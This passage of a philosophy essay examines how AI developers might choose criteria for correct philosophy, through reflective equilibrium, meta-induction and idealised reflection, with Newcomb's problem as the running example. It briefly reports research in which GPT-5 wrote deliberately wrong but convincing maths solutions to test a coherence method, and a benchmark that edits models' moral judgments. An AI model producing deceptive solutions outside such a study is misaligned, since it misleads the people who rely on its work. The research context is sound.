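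## Revising verdicts and criteria together: reflective equilibrium

Modus ponens and modus morons can each be defended by an argument that uses the rule itself, but hardly anyone has trouble choosing between them. People who have just watched a street sweeper go by won't infer rain from a wet street, so they give up modus morons. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that people justify all rules of inference this way. They amend a rule when it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. He granted that this is circular, but thought the circle was virtuous.

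According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun 2024), John Rawls named the method and used it to justify his theory of justice. Rawls started from "considered judgments", roughly those people make confidently, calmly and without a personal stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes him as allowing such judgments at every level of generality, from single situations to abstract conditions on a moral theory. A developer who finds dominance obvious could therefore include it among the starting judgments, alongside verdicts on cases. A principle or verdict is justified if it fits the person's other beliefs after suitable revision, and any belief may be revised.

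A wider version of the method also uses background theories. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) asks that the evidence for these theories be largely independent of the judgments and principles they assess, since otherwise the theories could only repeat a strong intuition, not correct it. For Newcomb's problem, a theory of causation might serve as a background theory, provided its supporters didn't choose it for its verdict on how many boxes to take.

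### Four replies to the sceptic

Reflective equilibrium looks like an answer to Chisholm because neither of his questions, (A) about verdicts or (B) about criteria, has to be answered first. The sceptic assumed that neither question has an answer independent of the other (Dependence) and that, if so, neither has an answer at all (Deadlock).

In 1989, Paul Moser denied Dependence. He starts from verdicts, as Chisholm did, but treats them as revisable and adjusts them and the criteria until they form the best overall explanation. Moser claimed that this doesn't beg the question against sceptics, because the revisions might end in scepticism about, say, the external world. That seems right for a sceptic who accepts a standard of knowledge and thinks that people fail to meet it. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Moser still answers (A) before (B), even if his answer is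 revisable. He therefore begs the question against anyone who thinks that (A) can't be answered first.

Cling's 1994 coherentism accepts Dependence and denies Deadlock. The coherentist balances beliefs against criteria until they support each other, and so answers both questions at once. However, Cling's starting point assumes without argument that Chisholm was wrong to think some verdicts need no criterion. The Encyclopedia suggests that this may have helped lead Cling to his later scepticism.

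Michael DePaul's 1988 coherentism also starts with both verdicts and criteria but takes no stand on Dependence, so it avoids begging the question against particularists and methodists. The Encyclopedia says that he begs the question against the sceptic by assuming that Deadlock is false. Strictly, someone who starts with answers to both questions need only hold that one of the sceptic's two assumptions is false, without saying which. That still begs the question, and by 2009 DePaul agreed with Chisholm that every response does.

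Earl Conee's applied evidentialism (2004) starts from how things seem, both about particular matters and about criteria, and counts this as evidence. It denies neither assumption at the outset. A person can report that two-boxing seems right without assuming that it is right. Reflection might end with no method seeming any good and the person suspending every judgment.

The obvious objection is that this is methodism, with reflective equilibrium as the criterion. Kevin McCain and William Rowley replied in 2014 that people can use a method without having any beliefs about it. Someone who never drives faster than 50 miles per hour keeps to a 50 limit, even if they have never heard of it. The reply works, but it implies that reflective equilibrium can give people good reasons before they have any reason to trust it. One of the things they come to believe may be that reflective equilibrium is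 a good method, which would be rule-circular. Anyone who accepts the truth-table argument for modus ponens may accept this too, and Conee's answer to the sceptic seems the best of the four. But it offers less to two developers who disagree about Newcomb's problem, because different things seem true to them.

### One cycle on Newcomb's problem

Suppose a single developer finds all of these plausible:

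(1) In Newcomb's problem, take only the opaque box.

(2) Leave the alarm off, because getting up early won't protect your heart.

(3) Follow the average-return rule.

(4) Follow dominance.

Verdict (2) is about the gene that causes both late rising and heart attacks. Assume the gene makes people less likely to set an alarm, without giving them any noticeable urge, and that the developer enjoys sleeping in.

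The four statements conflict. The average-return rule supports taking one box, but it also recommends setting the alarm, because people who set alarms have fewer heart attacks. Dominance supports leaving the alarm off, but it also recommends taking both boxes.

The developer can drop dominance and decide to set the alarm after all, or drop the average-return rule and take both boxes. Either revision gives up one principle and reverses one verdict. The remaining principle then implies both resulting verdicts, so nothing is left to revise. Goodman's instructions permit either revision, because the instructions depend on what a person is unwilling to give up.

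Unequal confidence could break the tie. A developer who is more confident about the alarm than about the boxes has a reason to prefer dominance, and this is a sensible way to become a two-boxer. But a one-boxer may be more confident about the boxes. Adding cases doesn't obviously help either, because the result depends on which cases are added. For example, the judgment that one should cooperate with an exact copy of oneself in a Prisoner's Dilemma favours the average-return rule.

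A developer can also keep both verdicts, taking one box and leaving the alarm off, by adopting functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. On this theory, agents ask which output of their decision procedure would have the best results. But it also recommends taking only one box when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Many people find this absurd, and a developer who agrees has a new conflict to resolve.

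### Coherent and wrong

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected to Goodman in 1980 that people in reflective equilibrium would still endorse some fallacies. Many gamblers think that after a long run of red, black is more likely than usual. They make this inference in particular cases and also accept the general rule on reflection, so their verdicts fit their principle. Stich and Nisbett found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught the rule.

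Defenders of the wide version can reply that probability theory belongs among the background theories, and that the wheel's record would refute the gambler. This reply works well for roulette but less well for philosophy, where there is no record to consult. It also assumes that gamblers would give probability theory enough weight. Stich and Nisbett suggested using the reflective equilibrium of the relevant experts instead. But somebody then has to identify the experts, and a developer who picks specialists in decision theory will mostly get two-boxers.

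Even when people commit no fallacies, where they end up may depend on where they start and on the order in which they think. A comment in *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, an online discussion from 2013, points out that a person may have several possible equilibria, depending on the order in which they consider arguments, or none, in which case their conclusions keep changing as they revisit old arguments.

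In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that reflective equilibrium isn't enough and that the starting judgments must themselves be reasonable. They imagined someone whose considered judgments include the claim that morality requires occasional random killing. Such a person could follow the method perfectly, make everything else fit that claim, and still hold an unreasonable view.

Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, agree that coherence isn't enough, but build further requirements into reflective equilibrium. One natural requirement is that some of the judgments be credible independently of how well they fit the others. This would exclude the random killer, but it also requires a way to tell which judgments are credible, and the method was supposed to avoid that problem. David Lewis, by contrast, thought that once philosophers have worked out the rival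 positions, choosing among them is a matter of opinion, though the opinions can still be true or false. A developer who accepts this still has to choose which opinion to train an AI to hold.

### Simulated equilibrium

These objections are hard to assess while "fit" remains a metaphor. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, replaced it with a formal model. A topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. A simulated thinker accepts some of the sentences, called commitments, and has a theory, which is a consistent set of sentences serving as principles. The model scores each combination of theory and commitments by

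*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher for theories that derive many sentences from few principles. Faithfulness falls when the thinker gives up initial commitments. The thinker picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. The process always stops because the score never falls and there are finitely many combinations.

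One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples has the same structure as the Newcomb cycle. The thinker starts with five commitments and two rival principles. Each principle implies three of the commitments, contradicts a fourth and leaves the fifth open. The thinker first adopts one principle along with the commitment it leaves open, then drops that commitment because a theory with a single principle scores better. Two end states tie for the highest score, and random choices along the way determine which one the thinker reaches. When Beisbart and colleagues reversed one of the five starting commitments, only one end state had the highest score.

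The Newcomb cycle must produce a tie in this model too. If we swap dominance with the average-return rule, and "take one box" with "leave the alarm off", all the implications still hold and the starting verdicts stay the same. The one-boxing and two-boxing states must therefore get equal scores whatever the three weights are, because the scores depend only on counts of sentences, not on what the sentences mean.

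The simulations also give the method some support. Of 500 runs from random starting points, 95 percent ended in a state with the highest possible score, and inconsistent commitments often became consistent. So the method usually meets its own standard, although that standard doesn't include truth.

Results for groups are less encouraging. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, but they still found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four variants of the model by Beisbart and colleagues. They concluded that its behaviour depends crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and declined to draw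 general conclusions about how well the variants perform.

Critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative. In the model, how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways to set the weights: they might be fixed by the method, vary with the topic, or be chosen by each thinker. But a rule for how many verdicts to give up for greater simplicity is itself a criterion. If thinkers choose it themselves, two of them can start with the same commitments and arguments and still properly reach different conclusions.

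### Which side gives way in a machine

A developer who wants a model to reach reflective equilibrium has already influenced the outcome, because training supplies the starting judgments. Developers can also change individual judgments afterwards. *CounterMoral* (2026) is a benchmark for such edits. One example edit replaces the judgment that confessing to a mistake demonstrates "accountability" with the judgment that it demonstrates "self-incrimination". If the model then reflected on its ethics, it would start from the edited judgment, and reflection would give it no reason to reverse the edit unless the new judgment conflicted with its others.

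Some models may not have stable judgments to start from. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, gave GPT, Mistral and Llama models descriptions of the same moral situation that differed in style and ethical framing. They report that the models were not reliably consistent with their earlier responses. If so, the equilibrium a model reaches could depend on the phrasing of the cases.

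The developer also has to decide what the model can revise. In *Reflect* (2026), a model critiques and revises its answers to fit a fixed written constitution. This is still methodism, since only the answers can change. If the constitution contained the average-return rule, the model would change "leave the alarm off" to "set the alarm", and the case would never count against the rule. *Reflect* acknowledges that the method may struggle with ethical concerns that the constitution doesn't state well. A developer could instead hold the answers constant and let the model rewrite the principles, which would be particularism.

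*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns against equating training with reflective equilibrium. Optimisation seeks the best solution to a fixed objective, whereas reflective equilibrium substantively revises principles and judgments. This contrast is slightly overstated, because Beisbart and colleagues' simulated thinkers also maximise a fixed score. They can, however, change both their principles and their verdicts, whereas only the answers can change in *Reflect*.

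Carlsmith recommends letting AI systems try to reach reflective equilibrium, perhaps even modifying themselves in a safely contained setting, and studying what happens. In one simple experiment, a developer would repeatedly give a model the four statements about boxes and alarms in random order and ask it to revise them until they fit together. If the model mostly became a two-boxer when dominance came first and a one-boxer when dominance came last, the developer could tell, without an answer key, that its conclusions depended more on the order than on the arguments.

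Experiments in which models revise principles against cases are hard to find. The closest is probably Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, who explicitly connect their work to reflective equilibrium, though their models revised answers to maths questions. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability according to a pretrained model:

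log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer, given the first) + …

A set of answers is therefore coherent if each is easy to predict from the others. To find such a set, the procedure repeatedly picks questions and has the model answer them again, given its answers to other questions.

The pretrained model largely determines the result, as Qiu and colleagues' example about sauces shows. Suppose 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70 percent divide equally among four combinations without mayonnaise. Mayonnaise isn't the most popular sauce for either food, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, because 30 percent of people choose it and only 17.5 percent choose each of the other combinations. By the same reasoning, a model would settle on whichever pair of answers about boxes and alarms its training had made most probable. Qiu and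 colleagues say that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. Under their theory, the best starting point is the model that most closely approximates the source of the correct answers, but nobody can tell which model that is for questions about rational choice.

In mathematics, coherence did help. A small Llama model with one billion parameters answered sets of 100 school maths problems over 40 rounds. Across 100 repetitions, its average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent, although no one told it which answers were right. On problems it had not practised on, accuracy rose from about 30 to about 40 percent.

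Another test used harder problems, for which GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A much weaker model gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions. But when the researchers measured how much each solution helped predict solutions to related problems, the honest ones scored higher. False mathematics presumably tends to conflict with other mathematics, but it's less clear that bad philosophy conflicts with other philosophy, since one-boxing with the alarm on and two-boxing with it off are both coherent.

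In early runs, the small model sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of answers that were coherent but inaccurate. The researchers reduced this by drawing new answers from the model's starting state half the time, much as faithfulness restrains the simulated thinkers. Even so, accuracy peaked about halfway through a run on average, at a mean of 45.9 percent, 10 points above the final figure. Part of that peak is due to chance, because accuracy fluctuates and the researchers picked the highest round afterwards. They could pick it only because they had the correct answers. A developer who ran the procedure on Newcomb's problem would have no such answers to check against, and so would not know whether to stop at round 20 or round 40.

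## Choosing a method by its prospects and its record: vindication and meta-induction

A person who can't check a method's answers may still have a good reason to use it. Suppose a surgeon says she doesn't know whether an operation will save a dying patient, but if anything can, an operation can. It then makes sense to operate, even though nobody has shown that the operation will probably work. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, used an example like this in 1938 to explain why people should reason inductively.

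Herbert Feigl, an Austrian-born philosopher, named this kind of defence vindication. In *De Principiis Non Disputandum…?* (1950), he observed that people who are challenged retreat to more and more general principles until they reach some they consider indisputable, and that argument often can't settle disagreements at that level. He distinguished validation, which derives a claim from accepted principles, from vindication, which shows that adopting a principle is the best means to a goal. A two-boxer can validate the advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem by deriving it from dominance. To vindicate dominance, the two-boxer would have to name a goal and show that dominance serves it better than other rules do.

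### If any method works

Reichenbach's goal was to find limiting frequencies. Take a lamp that flashes green or red once a day. If the proportion of green flashes settles towards some value as the days go on, that value is the limiting frequency. Reichenbach's rule of induction, the "straight rule", estimates it by the proportion so far, so after 90 green flashes in 100 days the estimate is 0.9. He argued as follows:

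(1) Either the proportion settles towards a limit or it doesn't.

(2) If it does, the straight rule's estimates will eventually get as close to the limit as anyone likes and stay there, because that is what having a limit means.

(3) If it doesn't, no method can find the limit, because there isn't one.

(4) So if any method finds the limit, the straight rule does.

The great attraction of this is that it needs no assumption that the future will resemble the past. But (2) is also true of infinitely many other rules. One adds 5 divided by the number of days to the proportion so far. After 100 days it gives 0.95, which is 0.05 too high, but after 10,000 days it is only 0.0005 too high. Another gives 0.1 for the first million days and then switches to the straight rule. As Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, if a long-run guarantee were enough to justify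 a rule's predictions, any prediction on any day would be justified, because some rule with that guarantee makes it.

The argument also vindicates less than people want from induction. Suppose the lamp shows green once, red twice, green four times, red eight times, and so on. The proportion of green swings between one-third and about two-thirds forever, so it has no limit, but anyone who spots the doubling can predict every flash. A clairvoyant could predict every flash even if there were no pattern. Reichenbach replied that an inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's success and expect it to continue. He didn't develop this reply, and Sterkenburg doubts that the straight rule could both predict events and keep track of rival predictors in the way the argument needs.

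### Judging a criterion by its results

Reichenbach's infinitely many rules have the same long-run prospects but different records so far. In the 1970s, the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed judging criteria of truth by what they achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two steps. First, we apply a criterion and see whether the results meet our goal. Then we show that this practical success is connected to truth, which Rescher thought we could do "only when all the pieces fit together".

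Amico objected that this makes Rescher a methodist. Whatever criterion we start with, Rescher ultimately tests it by coherence, whose authority he assumed from the outset. The objection seems right, though Rescher may not have minded, since he thought that people could overcome the problem of the criterion but not solve it. A developer who wants a model to believe truths about rational choice would get stuck at the first step, because nobody can tell whether the dominance rubric has achieved this without already knowing some of those truths.

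David Hume's objection applies even where everyone can see the record. A method's past success is a reason to expect more success only if the future will resemble the past, which is what a defence of induction was supposed to show. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks he can use records without making that assumption.

### The prediction game

*Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) describes a prediction game. Each day brings an event, written as a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for green and 0 for red. A fixed pool of methods predicts the event, and a loss function scores how far off each prediction was. The meta-inductivist sees the methods' predictions and their past losses before making its own prediction. Schurz assumes nothing about the events, which may be chaotic or come from an adversary who knows the meta-inductivist's strategy.

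Copying whichever method has done best so far can fail badly. Suppose the pool contains Always Green and Always Red, and the meta-inductivist must copy one of them. An adversary can light the other colour every day. The meta-inductivist is then wrong on all 1,000 days, while one of the two methods is right on at least 500. Any other strategy that has to name a single colour has the same weakness.

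The solution is to hedge by predicting a weighted average. A prediction of 0.5 is half a point off whichever colour comes up, so the adversary gains nothing by switching. The usual weights are exponential. If *L* is a method's total loss so far, its weight is proportional to

exp(−*ηL*),

where *η* sets how quickly the meta-inductivist responds to losses. With 4 methods and 1,000 days, the standard choice is *η* ≈ 0.105. A method 10 points behind the leader then has about 35 percent of the leader's weight, and one 50 points behind has about half a percent.

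Regret is the meta-inductivist's total loss minus that of the method that turns out to have done best. With *N* methods and *T* rounds, the guarantee, which *MetaCURL* (2024) states for any convex loss between 0 and 1, is that

regret ≤ √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

A loss function is convex if the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the individual predictions' losses. For *N* = 4 and *T* = 1,000, the bound is √(500 × 1.386), or about 26 points in total and 0.026 points per round.

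The proof tracks the methods' combined weight. Each method starts with a weight of 1, which shrinks by the exponential rule after each loss.

1. The combined weight starts at *N*. At the end it is at least exp(−*η* × the best method's total loss), because the best method alone still has that much.
2. If the meta-inductivist loses *ℓ* in a round, the methods with most of the weight must have lost too. One can show that the combined weight is then multiplied by at most exp(−*ηℓ* + *η*²/8).
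3. Combining these over *T* rounds and taking logarithms gives regret ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.
4. Choosing *η* = √(8 ln *N*/*T*) makes the two terms equal, at about 13 points each in the example, and their sum is the bound.

An adversary can therefore make the meta-inductivist do badly only by making every method in the pool do badly. The total bound also grows slowly. Over 100,000 rounds, it averages only 0.0026 points a round, and increasing the pool from 4 methods to 400 raises the total for 1,000 rounds only from 26 points to 55. For a game of unknown length, *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) gives a version in which *η* shrinks as the game goes on. The bound is then √(*T* ln *N*), or about 37 points for 4 methods over 1,000 rounds.

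The first step does not by itself support ordinary induction. In the second step, Schurz observes that inductive methods, including those of science, have so far predicted better than horoscopes, guesses and visions. The meta-inductivist therefore gives inductive methods most of the weight. Schurz argues that relying on this record isn't circular, because the first step used only mathematics.

### What the guarantee leaves out

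The theorem shows that meta-induction is optimal relative to a pool of methods, which is much weaker than showing that it is reliable. If the best of four methods loses 490 points in 1,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist may lose 516. If the loss is the distance between prediction and outcome, someone who ignored all four methods and predicted 0.5 every round would lose exactly 500. If a fifth method, outside the pool, predicts perfectly, the theorem doesn't help the meta-inductivist match it.

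Predictive success also doesn't establish that the theory behind a method is true. In Schurz's example, the success of Newton's laws with planets justifies relying on them to predict where a planet will be, but doesn't by itself justify believing that gravitational forces exist. He thinks justifying that belief takes inference to the best explanation, which requires further assumptions. Most philosophical claims look more like the claim that gravitational forces exist than like a prediction of a planet's position.

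Sterkenburg accepts the mathematics and thinks the whole argument may get closer to justifying induction than any before it. His reservations are mainly about the second step. A method can have the largest weight without deciding the prediction. If science had ten times the weight of each of 50 rivals, the rivals together would still have five-sixths of the total. Schurz therefore needs science to have been far more successful than its rivals. Even then, the argument only justifies following science for now, because a rival could start to do better and the meta-inductivist would then switch.

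Schurz replies that the evidence for any scientific theory is also provisional, which seems fair. He takes more seriously the complaint that the standard game justifies only predictions of the next event, and he extends the game to distant events and to past events that the methods' designers hadn't used. Sterkenburg also argued in a sequel, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (2019), that the first step needs a form of optimality that can cope with an expanding pool. The pool does expand, because people keep inventing methods, in philosophy as much as elsewhere.

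Bakshi (2025) raises a sharper objection in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*. A method that has agreed with ordinary induction every day until now but will disagree tomorrow has the same record, so it gets the same weight. If ordinary induction gives green a probability of 0.9 tomorrow and the other method gives it 0.1, a meta-inductivist with only these two methods in the pool predicts 0.5. Bakshi concludes that meta-induction can't justify ordinary induction even for now.

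Schurz would keep such twins out of the pool because they are needlessly complex. Bakshi answers that preferring simple methods is itself an inductive assumption about the world. The machine particularist needed the same preference to get from agreed verdicts to disputed ones, and there too the preference didn't come from the verdicts. The regret bound still applies, since it holds for any pool, but someone has to choose the pool before anyone can use the records to choose a method.

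### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the American computer scientist David Wolpert made famous in the 1990s, seem to rule out any general argument for induction. In a simple version, they imply that every method of prediction does equally well when averaged over all possible sequences of events. Over three days, for example, the lamp has eight possible sequences of flashes. Whatever a method predicts after two green flashes, it will be right in one of the two sequences that begin that way and wrong in the other. Likewise, on any day and after any earlier flashes, its prediction will be right in half of the sequences that are still possible. So every method, including the Contrarian, which predicts whichever colour has been rarer, averages 1.5 correct predictions out of 3.

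This doesn't contradict the regret bound. Suppose Always Green and Always Red are among four methods in a game of 1,000 days, and the loss is again the distance from the outcome. One of the two must lose 500 points or fewer, so the meta-inductivist can't lose more than 526. It loses at most 26 if the lamp is green every day. It does much better than guessing on some sequences and at most slightly worse on others, but the slightly worse sequences are so numerous that its average loss over all sequences is still exactly 500.

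Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much weight the irregular sequences deserve. According to SciPod's *Solving the logical conundrum of inductive inferences*, a popular summary of work by Schurz and Paul Thorn, the theorem matters only in fully chaotic systems, which are much rarer than ones with some regularity. But we know this only by induction. Giving all sequences the same probability isn't neutral either, since it implies that a lamp that has been green for 999 days is as likely to be red tomorrow as green. The theorems refute the claim that logic alone shows that induction does better on average, but Schurz claims only that meta-induction never does much worse than the best method available, whatever the sequence.

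### Keeping score in philosophy

A developer could put methods of philosophy in the pool instead of methods of prediction. One might rely on intuitions about cases, another on a preference for simple theories, and a third on the views of specialists. The developer would then give more weight to whichever did better, without first deciding which was right.

But the weights change only when losses come in. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) describes the usual setting, in which the forecaster learns every method's loss after each round, and mentions others in which it learns less. No version works if the forecaster learns nothing. Without feedback, the starting weights never change, so whoever chooses the methods in the pool decides the answer. A pool with one one-boxing method and one two-boxing method still recommends each with equal weight after a thousand questions,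 and adding a second version of dominance would raise the weight on two-boxing to two-thirds. With feedback, a duplicate does little harm, because it raises the bound for 1,000 rounds only from about 19 to 23.

Philosophy does get some feedback. A view about the mind may imply something that an experiment can test, and a theory of rational choice may turn out to contradict itself. A developer might also judge a method by its record on questions with known answers, if philosophical questions require the same skill. Or the developer could use a grader's marks as the losses. The theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee only that the system's marks from that grader are nearly as good as those of the highest-marked method in the pool.

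In Newcomb's problem, which player has the better record depends on how loss is measured, even when feedback is plentiful. Schurz's results extend from predictions to actions, so we can compare a one-boxer and a two-boxer who each play 1,000 rounds against a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. If the loss in each round is the shortfall from the maximum prize of $1,001,000, as a fraction of that prize, the one-boxer loses about 11 points in total and the two-boxer about 989. If the loss is instead the money, in thousands of dollars, that a player could have added by choosing differently with the boxes' contents fixed, the one-boxer loses 1,000 points and the two-boxer loses none.

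With either record, one method would get nearly all the weight. Both loss functions are easy to compute and neither hides any facts, but the first scores choices by the one-boxer's view of what makes a choice good, and the second by the two-boxer's. A loss function is therefore a criterion, so a developer who picks one has answered (B) before the game starts.

It is also unclear what counts as the same game. If both players choose from the same pair of boxes, the one who takes both earns $1,000 more every time. The one-boxer earns more only if each player has a separate pair, which the predictor fills based on that player's habits. One-boxers will say the second arrangement is the fair comparison, and two-boxers will say it gives the players unequal prizes.

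The choice of loss function also matters in ordinary forecasting, where people can often agree on it. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain has a probability of 0.7. If the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), saying 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 and saying 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. If the loss is the square of that distance, the figures are 0.21 and 0.30, so the forecaster does better by being honest. Most people want forecasters to report what they think, which settles the choice in favour of the squared loss. Philosophers have no comparable agreement about what a theory of rational choice should minimise.

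### When proofs settle the bets

Mathematics lies between the lamp and philosophy. Nobody can observe whether a conjecture is true, but someone may eventually prove it. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an algorithm that uses this delayed feedback. It assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language such as arithmetic and revises the probabilities over time.

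A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains the idea by comparing it to a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a price of 50 cents. Roughly, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast program and a limited amount to risk could make unlimited profits by trading at the reasoner's prices.

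Suppose the reasoner prices a share in "the 1,000th digit of pi is 7" at 30 cents, and does the same for the 10,000th digit, the 100,000th, and so on. As far as anyone knows, about one in ten of these sentences is true. A trader who keeps selling the shares earns an average of 20 cents on each once the digits are known. To stop this, a logical inductor has to bring its price close to 10 cents, which it can do long before anyone computes the later digits.

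The traders play much the same role as the methods in Schurz's pool, but their pool contains every strategy that a fast enough program could carry out, including those nobody has thought of. This partly answers Sterkenburg's worry about expanding pools. But the criterion only concerns the long run. We could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor. Reichenbach had the same problem with his infinitely many rules.

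The comparison with philosophy breaks down because a computation eventually settles each bet in the market for digits, whereas a share in "it is rational to take both boxes" would never pay out. Traders could still enforce some consistency. If this share and a share in its negation each cost 60 cents, a trader could sell both for $1.20, and only one of them could ever be worth $1. The two prices therefore have to add up to $1, but either share could be the one priced at 70 cents, with the other at 30.

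## Defining correct philosophy by idealised reflection

A share in "it is rational to take both boxes" could pay out if traders agreed on an event that would settle it. They might agree that the share is worth $1 if a group of clever, honest people would favour two boxes after discussing Newcomb's problem for a thousand years, and nothing otherwise. The traders wouldn't have to state a criterion of good philosophy, because they would leave that to the people in the discussion.

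An appeal to idealised reflection defines correct philosophy as what a person or group would conclude after thinking under specified better conditions. This approach attracts developers who would rather not settle philosophical questions themselves.

### From ideal observers to extrapolated volition

The strategy comes from ethics. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed, roughly, that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake or strong emotions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Other philosophers have similarly defined a person's own good as what the person would want with full information.

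*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea to AI. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humankind's volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't.

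Yudkowsky wanted distant versions of ourselves to be able to stop things more easily than start them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that these distant selves will value cheesecake hugely for reasons we can't understand. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

The general strategy is usually called indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. One-boxers and two-boxers would interpret this definition differently because they disagree about what a rational agent does. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also recommended that machine ethics draw on theories that define value by ideal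 preferences.

Christiano (2012) tried to make the idea precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, the proposal takes a mathematical model of one human brain and describes an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function, or rule for scoring outcomes, the brain comes up with. This goal is defined even if nobody runs the model, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is defined even if nobody counts them. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

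The comparison with primes makes the definition by idealised reflection look a little better than it is. Everybody means the same thing by "prime", but we could precisely describe the brain's environment as either a library or a monastery, and the brain might reach different conclusions in each.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that real people should do the reflecting. In what they call the long reflection, humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, deciding what to do with its future before doing anything irreversible. Real people can notice that a discussion is going badly and change how they run it. But they need ground rules, and somebody has to decide when they have reflected long enough.

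### Where the circle is

These proposals mainly concern values. Extended to philosophy in general, the strategy gives this definition:

(D) An answer to a philosophical question is correct if, and because, suitable thinkers would give it after reflecting under conditions C.

The word "because" means that the thinkers can't be wrong, so whether the definition works depends on how we describe C. Without "because", the thinkers might just be good at discovering truths that don't depend on them, as astronomers are. The developer would then need evidence that C makes thinkers reliable, which is hard to get without an answer key.

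If we require the thinkers to be unbiased, informed about everything relevant, good at reasoning and free from manipulation, we must already have some standard of good philosophical thinking to tell whether a group qualifies. But (D) was meant to define that standard. We could instead describe C in neutral terms, as ten people with a large library and a thousand years. Anyone can apply this description, but it doesn't ensure that the ten people do good philosophy, and (D) would make astrology correct if they ended up convinced by it.

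The choice of C is itself a philosophical question, so by (D) the right conditions are the ones that thinkers would choose under the right conditions. We could test a candidate by asking whether people who reflected under it would choose it again, but rival candidates can both pass. In a group of 100 thinkers who can vote to change their voting rule, 60 might prefer a simple majority and 40 a two-thirds majority. If they start with a simple majority, that rule survives by 60 votes to 40. If they start with two-thirds, a change needs 67 votes and gets only 60, so the two-thirds rule survives. If the same 60 favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the group reaches a conclusion under the simple majority rule but not under the two-thirds rule.

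Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls this kind of self-approval "too cheap". Someone who brainwashes a person into caring only about paperclips can probably also make the person grateful for having learned what really matters.

He also describes the thinkers trying to use the definition themselves. Suppose they have reached conditions C and ask whether two-boxing is rational. By (D), it is rational if they would say so under C. They are already under C, so they have to ask what they would say. If they try to say whatever is correct, they must ask again whether two-boxing is rational. They therefore need some other method of doing philosophy, which (D) doesn't supply. Yudkowsky recognised the difficulty in 2004, and wrote that we can't ask our volitions for an answer if we know no other way of finding one.

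### Reasoning well, longer time and open debate

"Reasoning well" is an evaluative term. It could be replaced with a neutral test, such as a hard exam in logic and probability, but one-boxers and two-boxers could both pass. Carlsmith discusses instead requiring the habits of reasoning that work best in subjects with right answers, such as a preference for simple theories in physics. He asks why those habits should have authority over values if there is no independent truth about values to find. People who think there is a fact about rational choice can answer that good habits of inquiry probably carry over to some extent. But a preference for simplicity doesn't decide between dominance and the average-return rule, since both are simple.

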